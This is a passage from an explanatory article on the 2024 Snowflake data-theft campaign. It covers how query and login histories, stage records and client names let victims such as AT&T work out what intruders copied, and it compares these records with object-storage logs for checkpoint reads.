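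A careful investigator would therefore report that the intruder copied all 40 million rows to a stage and probably downloaded them. Proof of the download has to come from elsewhere, such as a sample of the data that the thief offers for sale. Snowflake's *INTERNAL_STAGE_NETWORK_ACCESS_HISTORY view* describes a newer record of network requests to stages that includes the user and IP address. Victims in 2024 may not have had this view. Its entries come from the cloud provider that stores the files, so evidence of the download may depend on the same kind of storage log as evidence of a checkpoint read.

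If the intruder writes the table directly to an outside bucket, the `COPY INTO` statement is itself the export, and `ACCESS_HISTORY` can include the bucket's address.

### Customers had to do the searching

Snowflake and Mandiant could warn customers that intruders might have entered their accounts, but each customer had to search its own histories, or hire somebody to search them, to find out what the intruders had taken. Snowflake's guidance, as the security company Panorays relayed it, included a list of suspicious IP addresses to look for in `LOGIN_HISTORY`. Mandiant published a longer guide with sample queries on 17 June, 64 days after the first activity in its timeline.

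Some of the guide's queries need correcting. For example, the three that look for data staging omit the keyword `LIKE` from several conditions, so they would fail as printed. Even with that fixed, they would miss the group's stages, because they search for `CREATE STAGE` and the group used `CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE`. A customer who fixed only the missing keyword might have concluded that nobody had created a suspicious stage. The guide also warns that times an analyst converts to UTC return to their original zone on export unless the query also turns them into text.

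Companies use staging commands for their own backups, so Mandiant had to filter out several routine data-transfer programs to see the intruder's commands. It recommends comparing each user's activity with that user's own average, since a busy service account can run so many queries that an intruder's barely change the overall total. Two patterns still stood out in its investigations: compromised users suddenly read many more distinct tables than usual, and in one case the intruder ran several thousand identical queries on three separate days.

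The name of the client program also helped investigators. In one investigation, Mandiant found that the intruder explored the account with DBeaver, a widely available database tool, ran more specific queries with a Java program, and made the large downloads with SnowSQL, Snowflake's own command-line tool. The group also had its own tool, which Mandiant calls FROSTBITE. Duo reports that FROSTBITE listed users, roles and session IDs.

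Client names are most useful for accounts used by software. If a nightly reporting job always connects with the same program, a DBeaver session under that job's user name is hard to explain. The client name is weaker evidence when the account belongs to an analyst who already uses several tools, and SnowSQL would look normal in many companies. Snowflake also warns that it doesn't authenticate the client type in its login records, so an intruder can fake it, just as they can fake the user agent in S3's logs.

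Snowflake sometimes records these names incorrectly. Mandiant found one that read `C:\Program`, apparently because the software had split a folder name at the space. The same record included the versions of the software in use, which let Mandiant identify the exact version of the intruder's Java program.

### What AT&T could say about its call records

AT&T (2024) gave one of the more precise accounts of a theft in this campaign. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 12 July, it said intruders had copied files from its workspace on "a third-party cloud platform" (Snowflake) between 14 and 25 April. The files contained records of customers' calls and texts from about 1 May to 31 October 2022 and on 2 January 2023.

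AT&T also knew which fields the records contained. OPB's *AT&T says call and text data was stolen* (2024) reports that the records included the phone numbers customers had contacted, the number of calls and texts, and the total length of calls for a day or month. Some records also identified the cell sites involved. The records covered nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers but did not include the contents of any call or text.

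AT&T attributes the dates of the theft to "its investigation" and doesn't name a log. Snowflake's login and query histories are a likely source, since they contain this kind of information. The 14 April start also matches the earliest activity in Mandiant's timeline.

It is harder to tell how AT&T determined the period the call records covered. If the intruder's query had a date filter, or if AT&T kept each month's calls in a separate table, the text of the queries would have been enough. Otherwise, AT&T would have had to open the tables or examine a copy of the stolen files. It may have had one, because it first learned of the theft on 19 April from an intruder's claim to have its call records. AT&T evidently hadn't detected the theft from the query histories in the first five days, and by its own dates the copying continued for another six.

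By 10 June, 57 days after the campaign's first known activity, Ticketmaster and the car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts had confirmed only that they were investigating possible breaches. A post on a hacker forum had already suggested that Advance was a victim, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant finds 165 Snowflake customers were targeted in hacking campaign* (2024). As Snowflake customers, both companies should have had the same default query histories as AT&T, so missing records are unlikely to explain why they had not confirmed more.

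However, the timing of a public statement is a poor guide to what a company knows. AT&T waited 84 days after the intruder's claim to make its statement, because the US Justice Department decided in May and again in June that a delay was justified. A company may know which tables an intruder copied long before it knows how many people are in them, as Capital One found with its files.

AT&T said in July 2024 that authorities had apprehended at least one person. News reports from that November, listed by Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), describe a suspect's arrest in Canada and a US indictment of hackers accused of extorting $2.5 million from three victims.

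### A query record compared with an object read

Snowflake records queries by default, so a company that learned in June of a theft in April could still find the queries and identify what data someone had selected and when. It would have had no such record if someone had stolen a checkpoint from a storage bucket with default settings.

Snowflake can keep this record more easily than an object store can because it has far fewer entries to log. Copying a table of 40 million rows takes one `COPY INTO` statement and one `GET`, while a full read of the example checkpoint from S3 takes 119,400 requests.

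A query record shows which columns somebody selected and any conditions on the rows, but Snowflake's main histories can't prove that the files arrived. A record of an object read identifies what was read only by the object's key, but it may also show how many bytes the storage service sent and, on Azure, which part of the object they came from.

When an intruder reads a full checkpoint, the object key is usually enough to establish what they received, without a query. Shard 12 of step 40,000, for example, normally has fixed contents, and the checkpoint's index lists the parameters in it. But if the intruder fetched only 300 pieces of the shard from S3, neither log would show which layers those pieces contained. If an intruder had instead selected three columns from a Snowflake table, the query text would include the column names.
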